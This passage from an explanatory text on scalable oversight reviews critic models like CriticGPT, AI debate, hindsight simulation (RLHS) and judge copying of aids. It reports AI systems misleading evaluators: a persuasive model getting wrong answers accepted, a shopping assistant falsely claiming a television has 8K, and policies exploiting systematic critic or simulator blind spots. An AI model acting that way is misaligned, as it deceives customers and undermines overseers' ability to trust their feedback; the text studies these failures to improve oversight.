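4. The contractor rates whether each critique found the bug, whether it invented others, and how helpful it was.
5. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the critic trains against it.

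CriticGPT found substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. They typically had five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When reviewers edited its critiques, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so their main contribution was removing some of its mistakes.

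A longer list of complaints catches more bugs but also contains more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. Testing this would have meant collecting a separate dataset and training a separate policy for each setting, which was too expensive.

In one study, researchers ran a critic model on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one judge had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second judges reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted the critique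 too readily.

McAleese and colleagues say they assumed, but didn't test, that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They note that it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent errors of its own. Suppose 40 of every 100 programs contain a subtle bug. Judges working alone catch 8 of these and approve all 60 correct programs, so they make 32 mistakes. With a critic, they catch 28 but also reject 10 correct programs, so they make 22 mistakes.

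The verdicts have improved, but suppose the 12 bugs that still get through all come from interactions between two files, which this critic always misses. Training can then move the policy towards those bugs. If the false alarms all concern one unfamiliar library, the policy will learn to avoid that library needlessly. Developers can detect either problem only by training a policy on the assisted verdicts and checking its outputs another way.

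### Two models on opposite sides

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one model argued for its own answer, and after training it persuaded judges to accept more wrong answers. In *debate*, the judge also hears from an opponent. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two debaters defend different answers to the same question over successive rounds. A second version swaps their answers, which helps control for a judge who favours whichever debater speaks first.

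Debate rests on the hope that a false claim is hard to defend when an opponent tries to expose it. If one model says the funeral is on Tuesday, the other can quote the family's email that says Thursday. The judge then has to check one line instead of the whole correspondence. Debate may also help with claims that no single quotation can establish. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Proving this with quotations would mean listing every president's occupations, but in a debate the claim can stand if the opponent fails to name an exception.

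According to McAleese and colleagues, Khan's team found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because a single persuasive model had the opposite effect in Wen and colleagues' study. But McAleese and colleagues note that earlier work on debate mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The text contains the right answers to such questions, and the judge only lacks access to it. Some preference judgments, such as whether a letter is too formal for a widow, can't be settled by consulting a document.

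Saunders and colleagues tested a very simple form of debate and got a negative result. One model gives an answer and another criticises it, and the answer counts as good only if the criticism isn't helpful. They used a model's scores in place of human verdicts to test whether this method could tell honest summaries from misleading ones. It did worse than scoring the summaries directly, even when they selected the strongest of many criticisms. They suspect their measure of helpfulness favoured petty complaints over serious ones, and they don't rule out that debate would work with larger models.

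Debate also depends on at least one debater detecting the fault. If neither model detects that the florist's payment failed, even a well-argued debate won't reveal the failure to the judge.

### Showing what happens next

None of these aids shows the judge an output's likely consequences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate those consequences and show them to the judge before asking for a verdict. Their main example is a shopping assistant.

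Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on whether it was the cheapest suitable option. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it, buying any of them scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0.

| What the assistant says | Value the customer expects | Value after the outcome |
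|---|---|---|
| "Television A has 8K" (false) | 1 | −1 |
| "None of these has 8K" | 0 | 0 |

A judge who believes the assistant prefers the false reply. A judge who learns what happened prefers the true one. The method therefore has four steps:

1. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A simulator predicts what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
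3. The judge sees this outcome and compares the conversation with another one.
4. Training uses the comparison in the usual way.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models with and without simulated outcomes, using a larger Llama model as customer, judge and simulator. Satisfaction rose during training in both cases, but the true value of customers' decisions rose only with simulated outcomes and fell below zero with immediate feedback.

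They then tested two finished models on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after making their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
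| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. But people in this study evaluated only the finished models. An AI judge made all the training judgments, so the study does not show whether human judges would use simulated outcomes as effectively. People who bought nothing also received no further information, so they would not have known to give a lower rating to a model that wrongly told them nothing was suitable.

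### If the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator does little harm, because it predicts the outcome without reading the assistant's reply. The assistant therefore can't make the predicted outcome more favorable by praising a product.

This works when the simulator's errors are random. If it is wrong about a random 20% of televisions, the false reply has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which is still lower than the true reply's 0. But if the simulator always wrongly lists one brand as having 8K, then selling that brand to people who need 8K scores 1 every time, and the policy will learn to do it. The assistant can therefore still gain by steering customers towards whatever the simulator overrates, even though it no longer gains by misleading the judge about the outcome.

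Televisions are also an easy case, because a table of features records whether each one has 8K. If a developer wants to know how a widow will feel about a letter that mentions her husband's suicide, a simulator can offer only a language model's guess, and the judge may take that guess too seriously. For outcomes like this, it is probably better to wait, ask a few real recipients, and use their answers to check the simulator.

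RLHS is still the only one of these projects that trained policies both with and without its aid.

| Study | Aid | Compared verdicts with and without the aid? | Compared trained policies with and without the aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Cited sources | No | No |
| Menick and colleagues | Word-for-word quotations | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Splitting the task | No | No, but people who had read the books rated the final policy |
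| Saunders and colleagues | Critiques | Yes: more flaws found, no clear gain in comparisons | No |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critiques | Yes: more complete reviews, more false alarms | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated outcomes | Yes: ratings of the misleading model fell | Yes, with an AI judge |

### More time and more expertise

Developers could also keep the task the same and hire better judges or give them more time. Each of WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons took about ten minutes, for a total of roughly 3,600 hours. The contractors were mostly graduates, passed a paid trial, and earned an hourly rate instead of a fee per comparison, which removed one reason to rush. Any two contractors agreed 73% of the time on average, counting half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other called a tie. People who had read a whole book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written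 summaries of it was better.

These rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that more time or knowledge raises agreement. Judges can also agree and still be wrong. Menick and colleagues admitted judges to their main pool only if they agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test questions. This makes the data more consistent, but it also selects people who share the researchers' blind spots, and judges of this kind marked "wings" as supported.

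The CriticGPT study shows the limits of time and experience most clearly. Programmers with 50 minutes per review still missed bugs that a model found. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the human reviews were shorter, the reviewers sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some bugs were hard to find. More time might help with the first, but the second requires an expert who knows the library.

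Whether slow judging is worth the extra time depends on the mistakes quick judges make. Suppose a quick judge takes one minute and is right 60% of the time, while a careful one takes eleven minutes and is right 75% of the time. If quick judges make independent mistakes, the majority of eleven of them is also right about 75% of the time, for the same total judging time. But suppose a wrong answer is so convincing that each quick judge is right only 40% of the time. The majority of eleven is then right only about 25% of the time, and adding more quick judges lowers that further. Careful judges are therefore most valuable on outputs designed, or trained, to look right.

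A developer can combine methods. Quick judges could label most pairs, and careful judges could label a random sample of those pairs. If the two groups disagree mainly on particular kinds of output, such as long or confident answers, the careful judges should take over labeling those kinds.

### Judges who copy the aid

Judges can also let an aid replace their own judgement. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, and that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, a problem known as *automation bias*. A judge who sees a footnote may trust the claim without reading the source.

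The studies of critiques give mixed evidence. In Saunders and colleagues' study, judges edited only 15% of the model's criticisms they accepted, but the share of valid criticisms hardly fell. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers often deleted the critic model's comments, so they weren't just approving whatever it wrote. McAleese and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people working with a model answered test questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone.

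A judge can improve on a critic's accuracy only by being right in most of the cases where the judge overrules the critic. Suppose a judge choosing between two answers is right 70% of the time, a critic is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 38% of pairs, and the critic will be right in about 63% of those disagreements.

| What the judge does when they disagree | Accuracy |
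|---|---|
| Always keeps their own verdict | 70% |
| Always accepts the critic's verdict | 80% |
| Reconsiders, and is then right in 75% of disagreements | 84.5% |

The judge improves on the critic only by settling more than 63% of the disagreements correctly. If the judge always defers to the critic, the verdicts are AI feedback labelled as human feedback, and the developer pays for a judge who provides no independent check.

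Copying can also make the data look better than they are. Two such judges working alone would agree on 58% of pairs. If both copy the same critic, they agree on every pair, including the 20% that the critic gets wrong. A rise in agreement after developers introduce an aid is therefore not evidence that verdicts have become more accurate.

Developers can test for copying by occasionally showing judges a critique the developers know is wrong and counting how many judges accept it. They can also record each judge's verdict before and after the aid appears. This takes longer, and a judge who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so it makes sense to do this only on a sample of pairs. The pairs where a judge first chose correctly and then switched to the critic's wrong answer show where the aid does harm.
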